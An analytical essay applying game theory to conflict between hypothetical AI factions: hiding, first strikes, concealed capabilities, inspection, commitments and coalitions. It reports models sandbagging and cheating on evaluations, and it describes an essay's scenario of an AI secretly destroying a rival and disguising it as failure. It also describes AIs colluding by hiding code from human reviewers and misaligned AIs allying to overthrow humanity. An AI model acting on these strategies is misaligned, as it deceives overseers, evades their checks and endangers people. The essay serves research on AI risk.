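2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe does not.
3. No civilisation can verify what another intends.
4. A weak civilisation may become strong very suddenly.

The novel concludes that a civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it detects. This conclusion also depends on facts about weapons. A civilisation that detects another must be able to strike it, the strike must be decisive and require few resources, and retaliation must be unlikely.

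### Hiding is easier to justify than striking

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou (2026) models the argument as a game and checks the results in the proof language Lean. The need to survive and finite resources are not enough to lead to the novel's conclusion. Civilisations could still live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if somebody enforced their agreements, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they dealt with each other often.

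Suppose two civilisations have found each other, and each can wait or strike. Let M be the loss from being destroyed, q the chance that a strike succeeds, r the chance that the other side will strike, and K the cost of striking. A civilisation that waits expects to lose r × q × M. One that strikes pays K, and if its strike fails, the target strikes back, so it expects to lose (1 − q) × q × M + K. Striking is therefore better when

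r > 1 − q + K / (q × M).

If destruction is far worse than having to launch a strike, the last term is close to zero and the limit is about 1 − q, similar to Schelling's limit of 1 − h. A civilisation should then strike once it puts the danger above 10 percent if strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, or above 70 percent if they succeed 30 percent of the time.

In the novel, a "chain of suspicion" increases the danger because each side also fears that the other will strike out of fear. Ou finds that this makes war certain only under special conditions, a result similar to those of Schelling and of Baliga and Sjöström. If 10 percent of civilisations would strike regardless, and all the others would strike only if the risk of being attacked exceeded 30 percent, the risk would stay at 10 percent. It could rise to 100 percent if some peaceful civilisations would strike at even a very small risk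 of attack.

Striking may still be the safer choice below the limit, because neither side can be sure that the other will hold back. Ou finds that if each side's estimate of q is slightly inaccurate, both strike when q is above (1 − π)/2, where q is the chance that a strike succeeds and π is the share of actors that would strike regardless. If π is 10 percent, both strike when q is above 45 percent.

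Hiding needs much weaker assumptions. It is worthwhile when

rise in chance of detection × rise in danger once detected × M > benefits of openness + cost of hiding.

If some civilisations are hostile and openness makes detection more likely, hiding is the better choice when M is large enough, even if most strikes fail.

Ou also ran two kinds of simulation. In the first, successful strategies spread through a population of 100 civilisations. When 10 percent were hostile and strikes succeeded 70 percent of the time, nearly all the civilisations ended up hiding, but striking almost died out among those that weren't hostile. Strikers mostly killed civilisations that hadn't found them, and their failed strikes exposed them to others.

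In the second simulation, civilisations grew at different rates and used the formulas to decide whether to strike. Non-hostile civilisations struck 68 percent of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 percent of their peers. When Ou made strikes a hundred times as costly, the share of all discoveries that led to a strike fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. Ou presents the simulations as illustrations, since nobody has observed other civilisations.

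Equal strength protected the civilisations in Ou's simulation, whereas Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that it can make war more likely. The results differ because the small civilisations in the simulation could do little harm to an attacker.

### The premises on Earth

AI factions would share a planet, its networks and probably some chip suppliers, so most of the novel's premises would apply less strongly to them.

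| What the argument needs | Civilisations in the novel | AI factions on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding works | A silent civilisation is hard to find. | Large data centres show up in satellite images and permits, but rivals cannot see how capable a model is. |
| Detection makes a strike possible | An attacker needs only the target's position. | A position is enough for a missile. A digital attack also needs a flaw that the target has not fixed. |
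| Strikes are cheap and decisive | One strike can destroy a whole civilisation. | A digital attack may be cheap, but backups and spare sites could survive it. |
| Retaliation is unlikely | The attacker can stay anonymous. | Attribution is slow and unreliable, but investigators have logs and can compare them. |
| Nobody can verify intentions | Messages take years and prove nothing. | Messages take less than a second. They prove little alone, but factions could also exchange records. |
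| The weak can suddenly grow strong | A civilisation can leap ahead before a reply arrives. | New data centres take many months, but a better training method could spread overnight. |

Hiding would gain an established faction little, because its rivals would find it anyway. Suppose a faction would lose 1,000 units of value if a rival destroyed it, and detection raises the chance of that by 5 percentage points. If openness raised its chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, hiding would reduce its expected loss by 0.4 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 20. If openness raised the chance only from 95 to 99 percent, the reduction would be 2, and the benefits of trade would outweigh it. Hiding might fail even in space, since Liu seems to have ignored very powerful telescopes, as Smith points out in *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd*.

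The argument better fits a newcomer, such as a fugitive copy running on rented machines. It might stay unnoticed, and stronger factions might destroy it with little effort before it grew. If several factions wanted it gone, each might leave the job to another, but that would not necessarily save it. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes a model by Navarro and Pereau in which the chance that at least one of many players strikes is about 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of striking and v is the benefit to each player of having the target destroyed. If the cost were a fifth of the benefit, that chance would be about 80 percent.

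Fast communication helps less than one might expect. In Ou's analysis of repeated dealings, each side threatens to answer any strike by striking in every later round. Let restraint on both sides be worth w per round, a strike on a restrained rival g, and mutual striking p. The threat keeps the peace if

discount rate × reply time ≤ log((g − p)/(g − w)).

With w = 1, g = 3, p = 0 and a discount rate of 5 percent a year, peace can survive a delay of up to about eight years before retaliation. AI factions, with delays of seconds, would be well within that limit, but civilisations a hundred light years apart would exceed it. The calculation also assumes that the victim survives to strike back. If the first strike destroys its target, the threat of retaliation is empty, as it is for Fearon's gunslingers.

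### Watchers the attacker has not noticed

Retaliation could also come from a third party that the attacker does not know about. Dam examined 16 analyses of whether to strike another agent first, most of them about alien civilisations or states, and found that ten consider only games in which all the players are known. Korhonen's argument, one of the exceptions, multiplies the chances that an attacker identifies, hits and destroys its target, and that no other civilisation responds. If each of these four chances is 95 percent, the attacker still faces about a 19 percent chance of punishment.

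In Dam's own model, an agent wants to survive as long as possible. In one example, it faces a known aggressor for three steps. If nobody else acts, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of those steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is guaranteed to be the better choice only if the agent puts the chance that an unseen party acts at 44.5 percent or less. Above that, the agent could reasonably hold beliefs that make striking worse, for example that unseen parties would attack anyone who strikes and help anyone who doesn't. Dam proves that when unseen parties can react as fast as the known rival, the limit is below 50 percent for every choice, unless the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it.

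This undermines confident arguments for both restraint and striking, and Dam says the results recommend neither. The balance shifts somewhat towards cooperation if no unseen party would help the agent and the agent knows exactly how the other side will behave. The limit for striking then stays below 50 percent, while the limit for cooperating can approach 100 percent and is 85 percent in one of Dam's examples.

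An AI faction would know who owned the largest data centres, but it might not know whether a government or another company's runaway agents were watching the same network. It would therefore have less reason than Liu's hunters to fear unknown observers, but it could not rule them out.

### Showing a weapon or keeping it secret

Factions that know all about each other's data centres could still hide what their models can do. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long) describes the choice that states face with secret military capabilities. If a state reveals a capability, its rival may find a countermeasure, but if the state keeps it secret, the rival will not be deterred by it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

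In an earlier example, two sides, A and B, dispute $100, and war costs each $20. Suppose each side offers the other a share equal to its estimate of the other's chance of winning. B thinks the chances are even, so it offers A $50. But A has a secret attack that raises its chance to 80 percent. Fighting is worth $80 − $20 = $60 to A, so A rejects the offer.

If A reveals the attack, B will raise its offer to $80 unless it can find a countermeasure. Let k be the probability that it can, in which case the chances are even again and A gets $50. Revealing the attack is then worth

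$80 − $30 × k

to A, which is more than $60 only if k is below two thirds. At 95 percent, A gets $51.50 by revealing and $60 by fighting, so it keeps its secret and there is a war.

For missile submarines, k is low because a rival that knows they exist still can't find them. For an attack through a software flaw, k may be close to 1, since B can fix the flaw within hours of learning about it. Factions that relied on such attacks would therefore find it hard to use their strength to negotiate a better deal, and could be more tempted to attack.

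Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt that the rival could counter it. Faction A might meet the first condition if it has many independent ways into the systems of its rival, B. It could use one to switch off an unimportant server, and B could fix the flaw that A used without becoming much safer. But B would also learn that A had been inside its network, and might treat the demonstration as the start of an attack.

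Partial disclosure can also mislead. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can reveal just enough about a weapon to make its rivals spend money defending against it. An AI faction could hint at a flaw in a certain kind of chip and lead its rival to replace thousands of them needlessly. This could backfire if the rival attacked before the supposed weapon was ready.

### Why rivals keep each other guessing

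Factions might create this uncertainty even if they started out knowing everything about each other. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, study models in which two states start with no secrets, decide how much to spend on their forces, and then bargain. They find that each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

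The $100 example shows one way this can happen. Suppose A can develop the secret attack for $5, and B can't see whether it has. If B were sure that A had not, it would offer $50, and A would do better to develop the attack and fight, for $60 − $5 = $55. If B were sure that A had developed it, B would offer $80, and A could save the $5 by not developing it. A would do the opposite of whatever B was sure of, so B has to guess. If B guesses that A lacks the attack when A has it, its offer is too low and A fights.

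Secrecy also makes preventive attacks more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that if states can see each other's military investments perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters any large shift of power and there is peace. If a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

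Both situations could arise between the same two AI factions, A and B. B could object to A's new data centre before it opened, but B could not see whether A had found a more efficient training method, and A could not easily prove that it hadn't.

### Models that play weak in tests

Developers and outside testers reported in 2025 and 2026 that language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Some models also gave wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging, when they had read that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also inflate their scores, as in the cheating that AISI found in its cyber evaluations, so a score can understate or overstate a model's capabilities.

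Such results show that a model can connect its performance to the consequences and adjust its answers. They are much weaker evidence about whether an AI faction could hide its strength from a rival. In the tests, the model had often just read why a low score would be useful, and it only had to fail the task it was given. A faction would have to work out for itself what its rival was looking for, and keep up the pretence across thousands of copies while still getting its own work done.

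Suppose each ordinary task has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing more ability than the faction wants to show. After 1,000 tasks that a rival can observe, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.995^1,000 ≈ 99 percent.

A model that underperforms crudely can also reveal that it is hiding its abilities. Random guessing on questions with four possible answers scores about 25 percent, so a model that scores 5 percent must know many of the answers it is avoiding.

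Developers can train a model to do its best, examine its internal activity and repeat a test as often as they like, but a rival could do these things only with a stolen copy. The rival could still watch the faction's purchases, products and response to real attacks, which are harder to fake than an answer in a test.

A model that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to look weak to evaluators. A faction has a reason to look strong if it wants to deter an attack, but weak if it is planning a surprise attack. Evidence that models hide abilities from evaluators therefore does not show whether a faction would hide its strength from rivals.

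### The silent war argument

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, A. Nobody argues that AI systems would fight without humans noticing. In this scenario, an artificial general intelligence hides from a rival, maps its weaknesses and backups, and waits for "the moment of absolute certainty". It might wait longer if it cannot confirm that it has found every backup. It then destroys every copy of the rival in a single strike and makes the result look like a technical failure. Humans would see only that an advanced AI project had stopped working for no clear reason.

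The essay is openly speculative, but parts of it are plausible. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed a week to work out who was behind a real attack, and nobody in that case was trying hard to deceive them. The argument's weak point is that an attacker has to break into its rival's systems to learn where the backups are, and every extra week inside gives the rival another chance to notice.

Suppose that an immediate attack would fail with probability 0.5, and each week of spying halves that. Each week there is also a 10 percent chance that the rival discovers the spying and ruins the plan. The overall chance of success is then:

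| Weeks of spying | Plan still secret | Attack works if secret | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 68% |
| 2 | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 73% | 94% | 68% |
| 4 | 66% | 97% | 64% |

The attacker's chance of success peaks at 71 percent, after two weeks. A faction that insisted on certainty would never attack, so the essay's premise could lead to a long, nervous peace. If factions were less cautious, some attacks would fail and the war would no longer be secret.

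Destroying offline backups is also hard to hide. The writer A. Nobody suggests using hacked robots, drones or people who do not know whom they are working for. These might hide who was responsible, but not that somebody had wrecked a storage site on the day an AI stopped working. An attacker may therefore have to leave more backups intact if it wants to attract less attention.

A. Nobody also argues that a single AI determined to destroy all others would force every other AI to attack first. But in Ou's model, whether the others attack depends on how common such AIs are and how often strikes succeed. If 5 percent of factions were like this and strikes succeeded 30 percent of the time, the others would do better to wait. If strikes succeeded 97 percent of the time, the others would all strike, because peace would be possible only if such factions made up no more than about 3 percent of the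 total. At a 70 percent success rate, the others could live in peace, but striking would be the safer choice for a faction that doubted the others' restraint.

A. Nobody's essay proposes looking for advanced AI projects that fail irreversibly without an outside cause. Such failures would be weak evidence of a silent war between AIs, because projects also fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose we start with a 1 percent chance that there is such a war, and the chance of seeing an unexplained failure is 90 percent if there is one and 30 percent if there is not. One such failure should raise the estimate only to about 3 percent. Signs that the weights had been deliberately corrupted would be much stronger evidence. A quiet period should lower the estimate, but the essay suggests that "nothing to report" could mean one AI has already won.

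Waiting for a perfect opportunity is also risky if the rival expects it. A weaker faction that thought a stronger one was quietly preparing could attack early, even if it would probably not win. Even a partial success might close off the stronger faction's hidden access and force it to spend time on repairs.

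## Ways to remove the incentive to strike first

A faction would have less reason to attack early if its rival could never get a perfect opportunity to strike. Each possible remedy changes a different quantity in the models of surprise attack.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves that survive an attack | Raises the payoff of the side that suffers the first strike | The rival may see them as weapons |
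| Visible limits on one's own ability to surprise | Lowers the chance that a surprise attack works | A faction can hide attack software |
| Evidence of innocence in a crisis | Lowers the chance of a mistaken attack | The two sides have to prepare it in advance |
| Inspection of code or weights | Reduces doubt about goals and strength | Weights are hard to interpret, and inspection exposes weaknesses |
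| Conditional commitments | Remove the gain from attacking a peaceful rival | The two sides may make commitments that clash |
| A merger or shared successor | Ends the rivalry | Power may shift before the deal is complete |

### Reserves that can only retaliate

Schelling pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Backups with their own chips would protect an AI faction in a similar way and so reduce strategic risk. But a reserve that can retaliate can usually also attack, so it may alarm the rival.

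Schelling favoured nuclear weapons that could destroy cities but not the other side's missiles, because their owner gains nothing by using them first. He compared this arrangement to the ancient practice of exchanging hostages. He also accepted that the United States should want Soviet submarines, as well as its own, to be safe, so that neither government had a reason to fire early.

AI factions would find it harder to build the kind of weapon Schelling wanted, one that can punish a rival without disarming it, because the things they value may also be the things they fight with. Software that shuts down a rival's data centres punishes and disarms it at once. An attack on the rival's chip suppliers would come closer to what Schelling wanted, since it would hold the rival back for years but leave its existing data centres running. Threatening such an attack would work poorly if both factions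 bought from the same suppliers.

Secure reserves could also make small conflicts more common. Schelling expected governments to be less afraid of limited war once neither side could win by an all-out surprise attack. Two AI factions with secure reserves might sabotage each other more often, with less at stake each time.

### Giving up the ability to surprise

In Schelling's game, where peace is worth 1 and a successful surprise attack is worth h, both sides attack if h is above 1, as Fearon's gunslingers would. Schelling showed that peace is still possible if surprise often fails. Let Q be the chance that an attempt at surprise succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt leads to a simultaneous attack, which is worth 0 to both. If Q is the same for both sides and each has a probability P of attacking by mistake, both prefer to hold back when

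Q < (1 − P) / h.

With h = 1.2 and P = 0.1, the limit is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. If surprise works 70 percent of the time, holding back is worth about 0.82 and attacking about 0.76. At 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.80 and attacking 0.86.

Each side therefore benefits from a limit on its own ability to surprise the other, as long as the other can see that limit. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the firm's vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. In the same way, a country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system.

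One faction can sometimes keep the peace by limiting only itself, but it has to go further than it would if both factions limited themselves. If B's chance of achieving surprise stays at 80 percent, A has to cut its own chance to below 30 percent before B prefers to hold back. If B's chance is above 83 percent, B will attack no matter how harmless A becomes, because attempting surprise is then worth more to B than peace.

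An AI faction could limit its ability to attack by reporting the flaws it finds in software that both sides use. Its rival could count the reported flaws but not the secret ones, so a faction that had found 100 flaws and reported 95 might still have enough for an attack. Two factions might do better to send all traffic between their networks through a few links that either side could cut. After one faction cut the links, its rival could not easily exploit a secret flaw in its network, although a backdoor already installed there might still work.

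### Why very low limits can be less stable

A treaty that reduces weapons on both sides can make a first strike easier. In Schelling's example, a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the launch site it targets.

| Missiles each side may keep | Missiles an attacker needs to leave fewer than 100 | Attacker's missiles per target |
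|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | 1 |
| 400 | More than 800 | 2 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | 3 |

A country that hides a few extra missiles can disarm its rival if the limit is 200 missiles, but it would have to hide more than 1,600 if the limit is 800. The example assumes that the attacker cannot see which targets it has already destroyed, and Schelling called it too simple to be a strong argument for arms races.

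The same reasoning applies to physical attacks on data centres. A treaty that left each AI faction with three large sites could be more dangerous than one that allowed fifty smaller ones. Having more sites would not protect a faction against an attack through a flaw they all share, so a treaty might also need to encourage different hardware and software at different sites.

### Proving that no attack is under way

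Schelling distinguished inspection that catches a guilty country from inspection that lets a country prove its innocence. A government planning a surprise attack will hide the evidence, but in a false alarm both sides want the truth to be known. Inspectors monitoring a treaty in peacetime can rely on finding nothing suspicious over many months. Inspectors in a crisis have only hours, so they need positive evidence of what each side's forces are doing.

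He therefore recommended giving inspectors more equipment and staff than their ordinary work required. Inspectors monitoring a nuclear test ban, for example, might be able to confirm during a crisis that neither side was preparing to attack. AI factions could similarly agree in advance on sensors and records that either could open to the other within seconds.

They might want to keep those records closed at other times. Schelling mentions a hurricane that put a very large share of America's main nuclear bombers out of action. An enemy that knew when this had happened would have known when to attack. An AI faction recovering from a bad software update would have the same reason for secrecy.

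A frightened faction could also make itself safer for a few days by disconnecting its data centres from one another and from its rival. The faction could not operate that way for long, just as bombers cannot stay in the air indefinitely, and the rival might wait. Schelling advised using such a period to negotiate limits that would let both sides return to normal, and deciding before the crisis began what to ask for.

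### Inspecting the rival's model

AI factions might also have remedies that governments lack. Clifton asks in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* whether advanced AI systems could overcome the main obstacles to bargaining that Fearon described, private information and unenforceable promises.

Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make factions reveal it. Suppose a faction's strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and its rival assumes the average, 5.5, if the faction stays silent. Factions with a strength of 6 or more then gain by proving it. The average among those that stay silent falls to 3, so factions at 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only factions with a strength of 1 have nothing to gain by revealing it.

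The process fails when a faction cannot prove its strength without weakening itself. In the earlier dispute over $100, A had a secret attack that raised its chance of winning to 80 percent, but B could probably fix the flaw if A revealed it. Clifton suggests that two AIs in this position could make copies of themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the originals needed to reach a deal, which here is A's 80 percent chance of winning but not the flaw. B could then offer A $80, which is more than the $60 A expects from war. B would keep $20, which is more than the nothing it expects from war.

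That requires the copies to understand each other. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* expresses doubt that they could, comparing AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Goldstein likewise lists the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as one reason to expect AI and humans to misjudge each other. Formal verification would not let the copies predict what a large model will do in a crisis.

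Even a perfect inspection shows only what the inspected copy is like. Suppose A runs 87,500 copies and B checks 300 of them at random. If 1 percent of them were running a different, hostile model, B would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten copies were hostile, the chance would be about 3 percent, and ten might be enough to launch an attack. B would also miss any copies on machines it didn't know about. Chips that reported what software they were running would help, if both sides trusted the chips.

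Inspection is also dangerous for the faction that allows it, because giving a rival full access to the weights would help the rival as much as stealing them would. Running the inspection on a sealed machine would reduce this danger, but the faction would have to trust whoever built the machine, and the copies running on it might find a way to send out more than the agreed report.

### Promises written into programs

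The table gives the payoffs for the earlier version of the $100 dispute in which whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.8. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | $50, $50 | $0, $60 |
| **A attacks** | $60, $0 | $30, $30 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Suppose that each hands the decision to a program, and that each program can read the other before it acts. A's program holds back if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get $50. If B submits anything else, A attacks and B gets at most $30. When both submit this program, neither can gain by switching to another, so peace is stable. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of outcome a program equilibrium in 2004.

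A rule that requires the two programs to be identical is fragile, since a stray space in one program's code could start a war. A program called FairBot instead holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it, so programs with different code can still cooperate. Clifton cites a more general result by Kalai and colleagues. If both sides know all the relevant facts, can make their commitments conditional on each other's, and share a source of randomness, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. In the example, that includes any efficient split that leaves both with more than $30.

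These results assume that the programs control what the factions do. A could submit a peaceful program and keep attack software outside that program's control, or replace the program once B had read it. B would then hold back while A attacked, and would get nothing. The factions would need a way to lock their programs in place before either could act on what it had read.

### Commitments that clash

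The wide choice of possible deals creates another problem. Suppose A commits to attacking unless it gets $60, and B does the same. Either could accept the other's demand, since $40 is better than the $30 it can expect from war. But together they have demanded $120, so they fight and get $30 each. Each may also rush to commit first, hoping the other will see the commitment and give way.

Clifton thinks that better ways of making promises believable would not solve this, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. The two sides could add a fallback, such as a coin toss to choose between their demands if they conflict. But they might then commit to incompatible fallbacks, and they would need another fallback to resolve that conflict.

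Another proposal would make failed bargaining less harmful. A faction could give itself a "surrogate goal", so that it would take a threat of something harmless, such as a simulation of clouds, as seriously as a threat against what it really cares about. A rival could then get the same concessions by making the harmless threat. If bargaining failed, carrying out that threat would do no real damage. For this to work, the rival would have to believe that the faction would respond to both threats in the same way.

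Making commitments more believable could increase conflict for a time. A faction has little reason to make threats that nobody believes. If better technology made threats ten times as common and only halved the share that ended in violence, there would be five times as much violence.

### Merging or building a successor

Two factions could avoid relying on each other's promises by merging. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs to companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to get managers and staff to serve the owners. Dai suggests this drawback might be smaller for AIs, which could build a third AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate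 at low cost* also predicts that AIs will cooperate much more easily than people do, for example by combining their utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them.

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6, and each side would lose a tenth of the total resources by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A successor that used 60 percent of the resources for A's goals and 40 percent for B's would give each side 0.1 more than war.

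The deal can fail if power shifts while the successor is being built. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.85, A could get 0.75 by fighting, so it would keep to the deal only if its share were at least 75 percent. But B would rather fight at the start than accept less than 30 percent, so no fixed division satisfies both. If A's chance rose only to 0.75, any share for A between 65 and 70 percent would work. The factions could make a deal more likely by finishing the successor quickly, or by freezing their own growth until it was ready.

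Today's language models also have no explicit utility functions that the factions could add together. The factions would have to work out each faction's goals and then check that the successor had the agreed mixture of them. Either faction could plant a backdoor in the successor while building it. If one faction obeyed a human owner who could still shut the successor down, the other faction's goals would also depend on that owner.

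### Would superintelligences still fight?

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects sufficiently intelligent systems to find a way around such problems. He argues that they could cooperate by reasoning about each other's code, or about what that code probably contains, and might then behave like a single agent. In his example, one AI secretly wants to make staples and another secretly wants to make paper clips, and people ask the second to check the first's designs. The first could hide code in its designs for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. The second would see the code and approve the designs without people noticing.

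Yudkowsky also describes present-day models as giant matrices whose contents nobody understands. This is consistent with his argument if a superintelligence can read what people can't, but nobody has demonstrated that ability. His argument also requires that the rival be unable to disguise its code from an equally capable reader.

Clifton agrees that advanced AIs might be much better than people at proving things and making binding promises, but gives three reasons they might still fight. A faction could fall dangerously behind while it builds a more transparent successor. AIs may become able to start a destructive conflict before they become able to inspect or redesign one another. And a very complex system might have no simple description of when it would fight, so a rival could find out only by running simulations that take a lot of compute.

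Whether the ability to disable a rival arrives before the ability to inspect one could matter more than how capable the systems eventually become. If it came two years earlier, the factions would have to rely on backups, limits and alarms in the meantime, much as governments do. Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that can already inspect each other.

Some goals would also make peace harder, however intelligent the agents are. In the $100 example, suppose that each faction likes every dollar it gets and dislikes every dollar its rival gets, but half as strongly. Each would then insist on at least $43 instead of $30. If each disliked its rival's gains as much as it liked its own, no split would be better than war for both. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if it rewarded AIs for beating their opponents instead of for doing well. Developers could reduce that risk by changing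 how they score models that train against one another.

### Coalitions with people or against them

Neither peace nor war between AI factions is necessarily good for people. Yudkowsky expects that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because people could not reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) compares people in such a world to kindergartners among teachers. The teachers can run more powerful organisations and draw on a century of experience with children.

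Some people hope to prevent this by setting AIs against one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes the idea as putting AIs in situations where each gains by betraying the others and helping humans, but argues that they would ally against humans anyway.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post of Buterin's essay, Lukas Finnveden also expects several misaligned superintelligences to overthrow humanity together and share what they take. Tom Davidson asks why they would all prefer one another to a human ally. A single faction that sided with people could expose the rest. Another commenter suggests that an AI might rather make a deal with humanity for 80 percent of all future resources than split them three ways with two other AIs.

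Suppose three AIs have a 60 percent chance of taking over and would share the resources equally. Each can expect 20 percent of the resources on average. If humanity offers one of them 80 percent to defect, accepting is better when the chance that the humans win and keep their word is above 25 percent. An offer of 10 percent is never enough. With twenty AIs, each can expect only 3 percent, so an offer of 10 percent is better when that chance is above 30 percent. A larger coalition might therefore be easier to break up, unless its members could check one another's loyalty.

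Finnveden supports offering AIs such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. The AIs would probably find ways to communicate, and people would probably not credibly offer them a large share of the future. People might also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth once the AIs were much more intelligent than humans.

Davidson replies that people can make more believable promises than AIs can, because people can use courts and other legal institutions that they want to preserve. AIs that were planning to break the law and deceive people would have less reason to trust one another, and revolutionaries often turn on their allies after they win. He adds that a small offer could be enough for an AI that gained little from extra resources, and that an AI that informed on another might have evidence people could understand, such as the other AI's attempt to steal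 its own weights.

Finnveden answers that the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they did not have to rely on promises. He also thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer large shares of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, but thinks people might not be. Thane Ruthenis goes further, arguing that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once it no longer needed them. In his view, any tool it gave them for checking its promises would have a flaw they could not see.

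Based on this exchange, Davidson's proposal seems most useful early on, while people can still understand the evidence and have something the AIs need. Current models provide little evidence about which side is right. Goedecke takes one agent's notes about whether to help another agent as a sign that current language models do not cooperate by default.

An open war between AI factions might give people a chance to bargain with one side, but the factions would be attacking the power grids, networks and chip factories that people depend on. If one faction won outright, no other AI would be left to restrain it. A lasting peace could protect people if at least one powerful faction cared about them and insisted on their safety as part of the deal.

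Governments could try to become the enforcer. Kokotajlo thinks that attack generally beats defence with AI, but that international regulation of AI development could still work, under an authority he compares to the UN Security Council. Noah Weinberger objects that the United States and China are competing to build AI and can both veto the council's decisions.

People could take part in some remedies more easily than others. Human inspectors can count data centres, examine offline reserves and watch the links between two networks. They could not follow two superintelligences comparing each other's weights, and would have to rely on the AIs' own account of what a jointly built successor was meant to do.
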